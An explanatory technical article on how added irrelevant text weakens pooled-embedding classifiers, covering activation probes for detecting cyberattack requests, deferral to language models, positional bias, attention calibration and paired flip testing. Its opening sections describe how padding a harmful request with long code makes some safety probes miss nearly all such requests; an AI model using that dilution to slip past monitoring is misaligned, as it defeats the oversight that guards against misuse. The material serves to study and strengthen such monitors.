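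An automated search also produced a probe that uses maximum pooling. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature over the text. It missed 4.8% of long positive prompts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of long harmless ones. Its overall error did not differ significantly from that of the selected rolling-window probe. However, the search ranked candidates partly on long prompts, which gave it an advantage over the other probes trained on short prompts.

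The overall error rate can hide failures on long inputs. The attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long positive prompts, but its weighted average error across all the test sets was only 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected rolling-window probe.

### Training on long prompts

The researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts, which reduced its miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%. Attention pooling can therefore work at this length if the training data contain similar amounts of irrelevant text. Wikipedia text in the training data helped the recurrent networks of Maini and colleagues in the same way.

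Training with long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The token vectors of a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the full training set did not fit on the accelerator chips, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe achieved most of the same reduction in misses without any long training prompts, and its false alarm rate on long prompts was almost the same as that of the probe trained with them.

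The difference between 1.3% and 3.0% is too small to show that training on long prompts is better. On 231 prompts, 3.0% is seven misses, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.5% to 6%. The test set for the probe trained on long prompts was also probably slightly different, because its results do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the same 231 positive and 812 harmless ones.

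The choice depends partly on how often a developer has to retrain the probe. The extra compute matters little for a single training run, but it would greatly increase the total compute needed for a search over thousands of designs, like the one with AlphaEvolve.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Deferral means passing a probe's doubtful cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Probe scores at or below the lower threshold get a negative label, scores at or above the upper one get a positive label, and the language model decides the cases in between.

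The procedure chooses the thresholds on validation data. It starts with the language model classifying every prompt, then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step, it takes the option that adds the least error for each language-model call it avoids.

When the selected probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash, error was lowest with about 8% of prompts deferred. This error was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These figures cover all the test prompts, so they don't show how much deferral helps with long ones.

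Deferral can correct a diluted score only if the score stays between the thresholds. In the earlier example of mean pooling, a 40-token message has an average score of 1.2 and the added text averages −0.4. If the thresholds are −0.2 and 0.2, the probe labels the message positive with up to 66 added tokens and defers it with 67 to 279. With 280 or more, it labels the message negative and doesn't send it to the language model. A mean-pooled probe in the first stage would therefore tend to defer moderately diluted prompts and miss the most diluted ones.

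The second stage must also handle long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long positive prompts, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%, compared with 11.4% of short positive prompts. The selected probe missed fewer long positive prompts than any of the three language models, but it wrongly flagged slightly more long harmless ones.

Other developers divide the work differently. McKenzie and colleagues defer the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the scores of the probe and the language model. In their earlier work on cheap classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold for the first stage, and everything below it counts as harmless. If harmless inputs make up nearly all the traffic, the average cost per input is

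c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. A probe that costs 0.1% as much as the second stage and passes on 8% of harmless inputs reduces the cost to 8.1% of running the second stage on everything. In their tests, an exponential-average probe in the first stage cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

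A low first threshold makes early misses rarer, and it is practical because a second stage checks flagged inputs before any are refused. In one of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to send about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The small language model used as the first stage accounts for about 77% of the system's total compute, so a probe that needs almost no extra compute is an attractive replacement.

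### How far the results apply

The Gemini study tested different requests with and without code, so the rise from 13.7% on short positive prompts to 99.1% on long ones does not directly measure label flips. The requests in the long prompts do not seem to be harder, because several other probes caught nearly all of them. They may even be easier, since the selected probe missed 3.0% of the long positive prompts and 8.6% of the short ones. Comparisons between pooling rules on the same long prompts are therefore more reliable than comparisons between short and long prompts.

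All the added text was code on a subject related to the request. Code around a request for help with a cyberattack may be about security, so a maximum or rolling-window probe could flag the prompt because of the code. The long harmless prompts came from ordinary coding requests, so they do not test this. Harmless questions followed by a large collection of security tools might have a false alarm rate far above the 1.2% in the table.

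The study also has a wide gap in length between its short prompts and those near a million tokens, so it doesn't show at what length the mean and attention probes begin to fail, or whether their failures matter for inputs of a few thousand tokens. On McKenzie and colleagues' conversations, which had at most about 4,000 tokens, mean and attention pooling did better overall than a rolling window.

The ranking may also depend on the subject. Cyberattack requests can be short and self-contained, which suits a rule based on one strong passage. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on other subjects, such as ethics and news, with training and test texts from the same sources. Attention pooling did slightly better than the rolling window there, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. *Probing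 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared probes for deception, high-stakes situations and flattery of the user, and also found that the best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

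## Why text at the start often has the most effect

The effect of added text depends on its position as well as its length. In a causal model, a prefix, unlike a suffix, can change the original tokens' vectors. Many bidirectional models also give more weight to whatever comes first, even though every token can attend to all the others.

### Placeholder text in three positions

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), Lee, Goel and Ramchandran took 200 texts from each of five collections: PubMed abstracts, Paul Graham's essays, Amazon reviews, formal arguments and Reddit posts. They inserted Lorem Ipsum, mock Latin used as filler, at the beginning, middle or end of each text. The filler was 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as long as the text. They measured the cosine similarity between the pooled vectors of the original and altered texts.

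They tested a commercial model from Cohere and six open models, two for each of three position-encoding methods. These methods supply a transformer with information about word order:

- Absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the token's starting vector, as BERT does.
- Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so their dot product also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.
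- ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

For filler 20% as long as the text, the average similarities were as follows. The angles are the same figures in degrees.

| Position encoding | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 (28°) | 0.963 (16°) |
| Rotary | 0.819 (35°) | 0.968 (15°) |
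| ALiBi | 0.981 (11°) | 0.999 (3°) |

In all three kinds of model, similarity fell more when the filler came first. Plain averaging would give the same similarity, 0.981, wherever the filler went, if the text and the filler had unrelated average vectors of equal length.

The exact figures call for some caution because the paper does not list 20% among its lengths, and its abstract gives 12.3% as the largest difference between start and end, while the rotary figures differ by 15.4%. The table is also weak evidence that ALiBi is the most robust method. It covers only two models per method, and similarities are hard to compare between models, since Gao and colleagues found that unrelated sentences are far apart in some embedding models and close together in others.

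Truncation may have enlarged the difference between the effects of prefixes and suffixes. Lee and colleagues cut overlong inputs from the end, and three of their models accept only 512 tokens, so adding a prefix could cause the end of a long essay to be cut off, but adding a suffix could not.

They also removed sentences instead of adding filler. Median similarity was 10.6% lower after removing half the sentences from the beginning than after removing half from the end. Removing them from the middle reduced similarity about as little as removing them from the end.

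### The weight of each sentence

In a second test, Lee and colleagues estimated how much each sentence contributes to the pooled vector. They encoded every sentence separately, then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of sentence vectors closest to the vector of the whole text. On average, these sums accounted for 87.6% of the variation in the whole-text vectors. If a two-sentence text has weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the first sentence is weighted a third more heavily than the second.

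The weights tended to fall from the first sentence to the last. This could reflect the writing instead of the model, since people often put their main point first. Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and repeated the test. The weights still fell, and their correlation with position was −0.128 for absolute encoding, −0.116 for rotary encoding and −0.076 for ALiBi.

These correlations are far too consistent to be chance, but they are small, with position explaining less than 2% of the variation in the weights even for the largest. When texts are grouped by length, the correlation was strongest in those of 5 to 15 sentences, at about −0.2 for absolute and rotary encoding, and close to zero in those of more than 45. Most of the shorter texts should fit within 512 tokens, so truncation probably isn't the main cause. The bias may still exist in long texts, because extra weight on only the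 first few sentences would also produce a weak correlation over 50 sentences.

### Truncation or training data

Lee and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from truncation during training. Because the software usually cuts long training texts at the end and pads short ones there, the first position holds a real token in every example, while position 400 holds one in only some. If a position's influence grows with the number of real tokens the model has seen there, influence must decline from start to end. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how a model was trained.

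Earlier work suggests that the preference for early text comes instead from contrastive training, in which a model learns to give similar vectors to random excerpts from the same document. *Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) examined one embedding model after each stage of its training, comparing each document's vector with the vectors of ten equal pieces of the document. After training on predicting missing words, the model showed no noticeable preference for early pieces. The preference appeared after contrastive training, with both mean pooling and the model's usual pooling rule.

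Further training made the bias worse. It used MS MARCO, a large search dataset in which half of the relevant passages begin within the first 746 characters of their document. Coelho and colleagues suggest that models learn the bias from web pages, which often put the most important information first. Truncation alone probably doesn't explain the bias, because it didn't appear in the first training stage, which also used web documents.

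Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, directly tested how training data affects position bias. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write questions answerable from only one third. Three other models checked that each question matched the intended third. The researchers then trained four versions of each of eight models to find the right article for a question. The versions were trained on questions about beginnings, middles, ends or an equal mixture. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and the same range of article lengths.

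In all eight models, the bias followed the training data. Qwen3-0.6B, a causal model, is typical. The scores below are nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right text is nearer the top of the search results.

| Training questions | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after character 500 |
|---|---|---|
| About beginnings | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| About ends | 0.415 | 0.702 |

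The same thing happened in a model with no explicit position encoding. It also happened with four different pooling rules in a separate test on ModernBERT. Training on the mixture made the gap between the best and worst positions 56% to 87% smaller than in the most biased version of each model. Truncation may still create an initial tendency, but the data in the last stage of training can reverse it.

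A third study suggests that data isn't the whole explanation. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, studied models that match captions to images. They moved one segment of a caption through six positions and masked the rest. Every segment worked best at the beginning. They then trained a model on captions with the sentences in random order. In this model, moving the first segment from the beginning to the end reduced accuracy by 0.199, compared with 0.303 in the ordinary model, so shuffling removed only about a third of the loss. But Lee and colleagues' explanation could still apply, because shuffled captions vary in length and early positions therefore still hold real tokens more often than late ones.

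Models biased toward the start of a text can score higher on standard benchmarks, so a developer who picks the model with the best score may pick a biased one. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which most of the evidence comes early, the models that Yu and colleagues trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while those trained on the mixture averaged 0.357.

Not every model favours the beginning of a text. *PosIR* (2026), a search benchmark that controls for document length, found that most of its ten models did, but some favoured the end. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found that NV-embed-v2 scored almost the same for questions about the beginning of a passage (87.4 out of 100) as for questions about the end (88.1), while bge-m3 scored 88.6 and 80.4. Developers therefore have to measure the bias of the encoder they use.

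All this evidence comes from embedding models used for search or similarity. A classifier with a fine-tuned encoder could learn a similar bias if the text that determines the label usually comes first in its training examples.

### Whole articles in every order

Lorem Ipsum is unlike the text people usually add to a message. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) used real articles instead. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each into one document and encoded it with the articles in every possible order. Each article appeared in each position equally often, so differences between positions could not come from the articles. The documents also stayed within the models' limit of 8,192 tokens, so truncation at this stage could not explain the differences either.

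The researchers compared the document's vector with the vector of each article on its own. They tested mGTE, which uses first-token pooling, and jina-v3, which uses mean pooling. These are the average similarities for documents of three articles:

| Model and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
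| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

With German articles in mGTE, the document's vector was almost the same as that of the first article alone. The bias toward the first article was larger in German, Italian, Korean and Hindi than in English and Chinese. In mGTE, the bias in those four languages shrank as documents got longer, and with six German articles the fifth was represented about as well as the first. In English, the bias grew slightly with length.

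A long prefix can damage classification both by taking the position with the most influence and by moving the original text to a position with less.

### Why an average can depend on order

The jina-v3 results are compatible with mean pooling, even though the average of a set of vectors is the same in any order. Mean pooling averages the token vectors from the final layer, and position encoding and attention in every layer have already made those vectors depend on token order.

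Schuhmacher and colleagues measured this change in jina-v3. They averaged the final token vectors of each article within a document and compared the average with the vector of the same article encoded alone. In documents of three German articles, the similarity was 0.94 for the first article but only 0.53 for the second and 0.56 for the third.

The later articles' vectors probably moved towards the first article's. If three unrelated articles of equal length kept their standalone vectors, and those vectors had equal magnitude, their average would have a similarity of 0.58 with each. In jina-v3, the similarity with the first German article was 0.86, which is hard to explain unless the later articles' token vectors included some of its content.

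In the earlier equation for bidirectional models, this is the change in the average token scores, from s to s′ for the original text and from t to t′ for the added text. A prefix can change the original tokens' scores a great deal while its own scores stay nearly the same. A suffix would tend to do the reverse.

With first-token pooling, the pooling token's attention offers a more direct explanation. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided each document into 128-token blocks and measured how much mGTE's classification token attended to each block in the last six layers. It attended most to the first block. The attention pattern only partly matched the bias toward early text, and the researchers conclude that attention does not explain every detail of the bias.

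### Attention calibration

If the classification token pays too much attention to early text, spreading its attention more evenly should reduce the bias. Schuhmacher and colleagues do this with a method called attention calibration, which needs no retraining. In each attention head of the chosen layers, usually the last half, it works as follows:

1. The model computes the classification token's attention weights as usual.
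2. The method puts the classification token in a group of its own and divides the remaining tokens into consecutive groups of, for example, 128.
3. It gives every group the same total weight, while the tokens within a group keep their relative weights.
4. The model uses the new weights to update the classification token's vector and continues to the next layer.

With G groups, a token with weight a in a group with total weight A gets the new weight

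a′ = (a/A) · (1/G)

Suppose the classification token gives 40% of its attention to itself, 45% to the first group of text and 15% to the second. After calibration, each gets a third. Each token keeps its share of its group's weight, so a token with a fifth of the first group's weight falls from 9% to 6.7% of the total, while one with a fifth of the second group's weight rises from 3% to 6.7%.

For three German articles in mGTE, calibration changed the similarities from 0.94, 0.43 and 0.43 to 0.68, 0.60 and 0.59. This result is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone that attention contributes to the bias, because calibration changed only one token's attention weights. The method doesn't apply directly to a mean-pooled model such as jina-v3, which has no single token that collects the information.

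### Calibration in search

More even vectors are not necessarily more useful. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, tested whether calibration improves search. They also made two changes to the method. The first is a strength setting λ, which mixes the calibrated and original weights:

new weight = λ · calibrated weight + (1 − λ) · original weight

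The second change doesn't alter how much attention the pooling token gives itself and redistributes only the rest. In the middle layers of mGTE, that token gives 80% to 89% of its attention to itself. If the share is 85% and there are six groups, the original method cuts it to a sixth of the total and multiplies the attention on the text by 5.6. This increase has nothing to do with correcting for position.

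The test used questions about the beginning, middle or end of web passages of 500 to 1,024 words. One of the models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, uses last-token pooling, so for this model the method recalibrates the final token's attention instead of the first token's. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. "Moderate" means λ = 0.5 with both changes, and "full" means the original method. Both settings apply to the last half of the layers.

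| Model | Calibration | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE (first token) | None | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| | Moderate | 85.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| | Full | 79.4 | 79.6 | 74.2 |
| bge-m3 (first token) | None | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| | Moderate | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| | Full | 75.4 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 (last token) | None | 88.5 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| | Moderate | 83.1 | 81.2 | 75.1 |
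| | Full | 80.9 | 80.5 | 76.5 |

Without calibration, Qwen3 had the largest bias towards the beginning, even though its pooled vector comes from the last token. So last-token pooling doesn't always favour text near the end, despite the earlier findings that *Causal2Vec* cites. Calibrating only Qwen3's final layer made almost no difference, so much of the bias must arise in earlier layers.

Moderate calibration raised the middle and end scores of all three models and lowered the beginning scores by a smaller amount. In bge-m3, full calibration lowered the beginning score by 13.4 points and raised the end score by only 4.8. Michail and colleagues then applied the moderate setting to mGTE and bge-m3 on PosIR, which covers ten languages and 31 subject areas. The gap between the best and worst positions shrank for both models at every document length, by up to 43%. Overall search scores rose in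 three of four comparisons and fell by 0.08 points in the fourth.

### Equal weight for irrelevant text

Calibration makes the influence of each part of a text more equal, whether or not that part is relevant. This makes sense in search, where a future query could be about any part. But a classifier always answers the same question, and most of a long input may be irrelevant to it.

Suppose a 128-token complaint comes before a 384-token legal footer, and the complaint gets 60% of the pooling token's attention to the text while the footer gets 40%. The complaint fills one group and the footer fills three, so full calibration changes their shares to 25% and 75%. With λ = 0.5, the footer's share rises only to 57.5%. If the footer instead comes first and takes 90% of the attention, full calibration raises the complaint's share from 10% to 25%.

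In both orders, the complaint's weight equals its share of the tokens, n/(n + m), as in mean pooling. Full calibration removes the advantage of coming first but brings back ordinary dilution. It can also undo fine-tuning that makes the pooling token give more weight to the passages that matter. A similar reversal occurred in the mixed-language tests when a Korean article came before two English ones. The similarities were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67 before calibration and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.72 after it, so both English articles then scored higher than the Korean one.

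These similarities measure how far a vector moves but don't show whether the label changes, because a linear head's output changes only when the vector moves along the head's weights. Calibration also has little effect on short inputs. The version that preserves the pooling token's attention to itself changes nothing if the complaint and the footer together fit into one group of 128 tokens.

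## From a moved vector to a changed label

For a linear head, a short calculation shows how far the pooled vector has to move, and in which direction, to change the label.

### When a shift flips the label

Suppose added text moves the pooled vector from z to z + d. The decision score changes from S to

S′ = w·(z + d) + b = S + w·d

If the threshold is τ, a positive text has a margin of M = S − τ. Its label turns negative when w·d is −M or lower. A negative text turns positive when w·d is greater than τ − S.

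A positive label flips only if the component of d along w points opposite to w and is at least M/‖w‖ long, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same ratio as the distance from a vector to the boundary between the two labels.

In the parcel example, w = (2, −1) has a length of 2.24 and the margin is 1.0, so the boundary is 0.45 away. The legal footer moved the pooled vector from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.9), a shift of length 0.72 that points almost directly against w. The score fell from 1.0 to −0.6, which flipped the label. A shift of the same length at right angles to w would have moved the vector to (1.32, 1.14) and left the score at 1.0.

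A shift has its largest effect when it points directly along or against w. The score then changes by ‖w‖ · ‖d‖. A shift in a random direction usually has a much smaller effect. In D dimensions, its squared length is the sum of D squared components, one of them along w. No direction is special, so each component has an average share of 1/D. The typical change in the score, as a root mean square, is therefore

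‖w‖ · ‖d‖ / √D

For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity gives the length of the shift:

‖d‖ = √(2 − 2 cos)

If the cosine between the original and new vectors is 0.95, the shift has length 0.32 and can move the score by up to 0.32‖w‖. A shift in a random direction typically moves the score by that amount divided by √D, which is about 0.011‖w‖ for BERT's 768 dimensions. A random shift also brings w·z about 5% closer to zero on average, because the new vector must have length 1 too.

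Fawzi and colleagues prove that, to flip a linear classifier's label, random shifts have to be longer than the shortest flipping shift by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In their experiment, classifiers distinguished handwritten fours from fives in images of 784 pixels, close to BERT's 768 dimensions. For a linear classifier, the shortest flipping shift averaged 0.08 in length. Random shifts had to be 0.97 long, about 12 times as long, before 1% of them flipped the label. For a classifier with a curved boundary, the two lengths were 0.19 and 2.15, a similar ratio.

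### What cosine similarity leaves out

If a classification head has ‖w‖ = 10, no bias and a threshold of zero, a text with a score of 1.0 is 0.1 away from the boundary. A random shift that leaves a cosine of 0.95 between the original and shifted vectors typically changes the score by about 0.11, so the label almost never flips. A shift that points against w can flip the label at a cosine of 0.995.

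A very large shift can also leave the label unchanged. The text's vector has length 1 and a component of 0.1 along w. Keeping that component and reversing the rest of the vector gives a new vector with the same score, even though its cosine with the original is −0.98.

A developer who knows the head can still use cosine similarity to rule out a flip. If the vectors have unit length and the original vector is a distance g = M/‖w‖ from the boundary, the label cannot change while the cosine is above 1 − g²/2, which is 0.995 in this example. Lee and colleagues' similarities of 0.819 to 0.999 for filler correspond to shifts of 0.60 to 0.04, but calculating a flip rate from them would require a head and its margins.

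The cosine also depends on the scale of each number in the vector, but the head's weights can compensate for that scale. Suppose an encoder made the second number in the parcel example ten times as large, and training made the head's weight for that number ten times as small. Every score would stay the same, but the cosine between the message with and without the footer would rise from 0.77 to 0.99. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for a family of linear models and warn against using cosine similarity blindly in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*

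*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained linear heads to recognise toxic comments from unit vectors, then added random noise to the vectors. It reports that noise of size 0.02 reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing. The paper describes this noise as a rotation of about 1 degree, but 0.02 is the noise in each number. Over 896 numbers it adds up to a shift of about 0.6, or a rotation of 31 degrees, so the result doesn't show that tiny random shifts can ruin a classifier.

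Even a shift of that size doesn't explain a fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that the noise would change a typical score of 1 by about 0.6, which would flip the labels of roughly 5% of such texts. They also report results near chance after adding one fixed vector to every text. That changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly change their order, which is all that AUROC measures. A mistake in how the experiment processed the shifted vectors may therefore have caused the collapse.

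### Why real shifts are not random

Training aligns the weight vector w with differences between the two classes, and added text moves the pooled vector in directions in which texts differ. These directions can overlap, as they do when adding ordinary mail to a complaint lowers its score under mean pooling.

Shifts from similar sources, such as the footers of one company, may also vary in only a few directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) studies shifts restricted to a lower-dimensional subspace and finds that their effect lies between the random and worst cases. For a linear head, the worst shift within a randomly oriented subspace of k dimensions typically changes the score by ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ · √(k/D). With 48 of 768 dimensions, this change is a quarter of the overall worst case and about seven times the typical random change.

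Text length can also give shifts a consistent direction. If one class has longer texts in the training data, a head can use length as evidence for that class. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, found this in a fine-tuned BERT classifier that separated real news from fake. In the training data, 72% of the real articles filled BERT's 512-token limit but only 45% of the fake ones did, and the classifier learned to associate short articles with fake news.

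In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) deliberately created such a bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Yelp reviews after removing all the short negative reviews and all the long positive ones, with 127 tokens as the dividing line. The classifier was right on 100% of test reviews that were long and negative or short and positive, and on 0% of those that were short and negative or long and positive. A classifier trained on the full data scored 98.0% and 97.1% on the same two sets.

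Real classes usually overlap in length, which weakens the effect. When the length ranges in the Yelp training data overlapped by 80%, accuracy was 99% on the matching pattern and 89% on the opposite one. With 50% overlap, accuracy on the opposite one fell to 43%. Baillargeon and Lamontagne note that most public datasets don't have this problem, but that private collections may. They encountered the problem in insurance, where the files of very costly claims differ in length from ordinary ones.

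Freezing the encoder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained only RoBERTa's head on the biased data, accuracy was 98% on test data with the same length pattern and 51% on test data with the opposite pattern. The head could learn the bias because the encoder's vectors already contain information about length. *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* (2021) shows that a small classifier can predict a text's length from the vector of BERT's classification token, even when BERT hasn't been fine-tuned. Language models that learn a task from examples in a prompt can also learn a length bias. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), a difference of only three tokens between classes was enough to cause this on one dataset.

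Any added text makes an input longer, so if a head has learned to use length as a cue, fillers on different subjects will tend to push the score in the same direction. In the biased Yelp classifier, they would push it towards a negative review.

### Invariance tests

Many developers cannot inspect w, but they can compare a classifier's outputs with and without added text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers this way. One of its three test types, the invariance test, changes an input in a way that should not affect the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same. They adapted the idea from metamorphic testing, a software-engineering technique that checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should when nobody knows the correct output. An invariance test can therefore use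 unlabelled text.

Some CheckList tests add irrelevant text. One adds random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines, and five sentiment classifiers failed on 7.4% to 24.8% of the tweets. Another adds an irrelevant sentence to a passage before a model answers a question about it.

CheckList counts an invariance failure only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. This excludes borderline texts whose label flips after a small change in score. But a filter acts on the label, so it still misses a complaint whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49. A study of added text should count every flip and report the size of the score change separately.

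CheckList also includes a directional test, which is useful as a control. It adds text that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a second complaint to a complaint should not make the classifier less likely to label the text a complaint. If it does, the problem extends beyond irrelevant text.

### A paired test, step by step

A paired test compares each original text with the same text plus an addition, so differences between messages cannot explain the result.

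1. Collect original texts from both classes with known labels, and include some with small margins. Set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed.
2. Choose several types of added text, such as footers, quoted emails on the same subject, unrelated articles and placeholder text. Use many examples of each type, since a result from one footer may apply only to that footer.
3. Ask people to label the combined inputs without seeing the original labels. Drop any pair in which the addition changes the correct label.
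4. Vary the length of the addition relative to the original, and place it before, inside and after the original. Check each combined input for truncation.
5. Classify each original twice and each combined input once, with the same software and settings.
6. Count flips from positive to negative and from negative to positive separately, within each true class.

The type of filler matters because scrambled text can affect an encoder in ways that ordinary text does not. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) removed either one sentence or an equal number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and compared BERT's classification-token vectors with those of the intact passages. Removing random words moved the set of vectors about twice as far from the original set (a distance of 8.6) as removing a sentence did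 (4.1). Adding text is a different change, but a test that uses random words as filler could similarly measure how a classifier reacts to broken language rather than to ordinary irrelevant text such as a legal footer.

### The noise level

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the label changes. Running each original a second time in step 5 shows how much of this rate is noise. A pooled classifier should give almost identical scores each time it runs on the same machine with the same settings, so noise should be close to zero. Rounding differences can still change a borderline label, and a hosted service may vary more.

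Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out what noise does to a flip rate. They study language-model agents that make medical decisions, where the question is whether a patient's demographic description changes the decision. The mathematics is the same for added text. Suppose a classifier labels a text positive with probability p₀ without the addition and p₁ with it. If each version runs once, the labels differ with probability

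p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The terms in square brackets are the chances that two runs on the same input disagree, without and with the added text. Their average is the noise level, and the expected flip rate exceeds it by only the square of the change in probability. If the added text lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the noise level is 25% and the expected flip rate is 26%. A flip rate close to the noise level therefore doesn't show that the added text has no effect. For a perfectly repeatable classifier, each probability is 0 or 1, so the noise level is zero and the added text caused every flip.

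### McNemar's test

Noise flips labels in both directions, while a real effect often favours one. McNemar's test, which is standard for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses it to compare agreement among annotators or models on the same medical prompts before and after changes that don't alter the medical content.

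The following invented results are for 200 complaints and 200 other messages, each with and without a footer:

| Label without footer → with footer | Complaints | Other messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive → positive | 164 | 6 | 170 |
| Positive → negative | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Negative → positive | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Negative → negative | 19 | 187 | 206 |

In total, 24 of the 400 labels flipped, a flip rate of 6%. The test ignores the 376 pairs that kept their label. If f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of flips in the two directions, its statistic is

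(f₁ − f₂)² / (f₁ + f₂)

With 18 flips in one direction and 6 in the other, the statistic is 144/24 = 6.0, which gives a p-value of 0.014. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely.

For small numbers, an exact version treats each flip as the toss of a fair coin. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the formula as

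P = min{1, 2 · Pr[Binom(f₁ + f₂, ½) ≤ min(f₁, f₂)]}

Here it gives 0.023. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 flips and an approximation like the first formula for 25 or more. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) considers the exact version too cautious and recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.015 here. With the exact version, five or fewer flips cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, so a classifier that rarely flips needs a large test set.

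Testing each class separately is more informative because the combined test mixes two effects that partly cancel. Among the complaints, 16 changed from correct to missed and 1 changed the other way (exact p = 0.0003), so the footer clearly causes misses. Among the other messages, 5 changed from correct to false alarms and 2 changed the other way (exact p = 0.45), which is too weak to show that the footer causes false alarms.

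The combined result also depends on the proportion of complaints. If only 5% of real mail were complaints, the same rates would give about 14 flips to negative and 24 to positive per 1,000 messages, so the overall direction would reverse.

McNemar's test can miss an effect that pushes different texts in opposite directions. If the footer flipped 12 of the 400 labels each way, the p-value would be 1 even though the flip rate would be 6%. Running the originals again without the footer gives an estimate of how many labels change from noise alone. If only 2 of the 400 changed, noise could not plausibly account for 24 flips.

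The test also assumes the pairs are independent. Adding three footers to each of 400 messages doesn't produce 1,200 independent pairs, because a message with a small margin may flip with all three. One solution is to test each combination of filler, length and position separately, using every message once in each test. Four fillers, four lengths and three positions then require 48 tests, and two or three would fall below 0.05 by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* uses Holm's correction for this problem. With 48 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/48, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/47, and so on until one fails.

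### What to measure at each level

A flip rate alone doesn't show why labels changed or how close the others came to changing. Measurements at four levels give a fuller account:

| Level | Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled vector | Cosine similarity to the original vector | How far the vector turned |
| Decision score | Share of the margin lost | How close the label came to flipping |
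| Label | Flip rate in each direction, with the noise level | How often the output changed |
| Errors | False negative and false positive rates at the fixed threshold | Whether the classifier became less accurate |

The share of the margin lost is

(S − S′) / (S − τ)

With a linear head, this is the movement along w divided by the distance to the boundary. The formula needs only the scores, so it also works for negative texts and nonlinear heads. A value above 1 means the label flipped, and a negative value means the text moved further from the threshold. In the parcel example, the value is 1.6.

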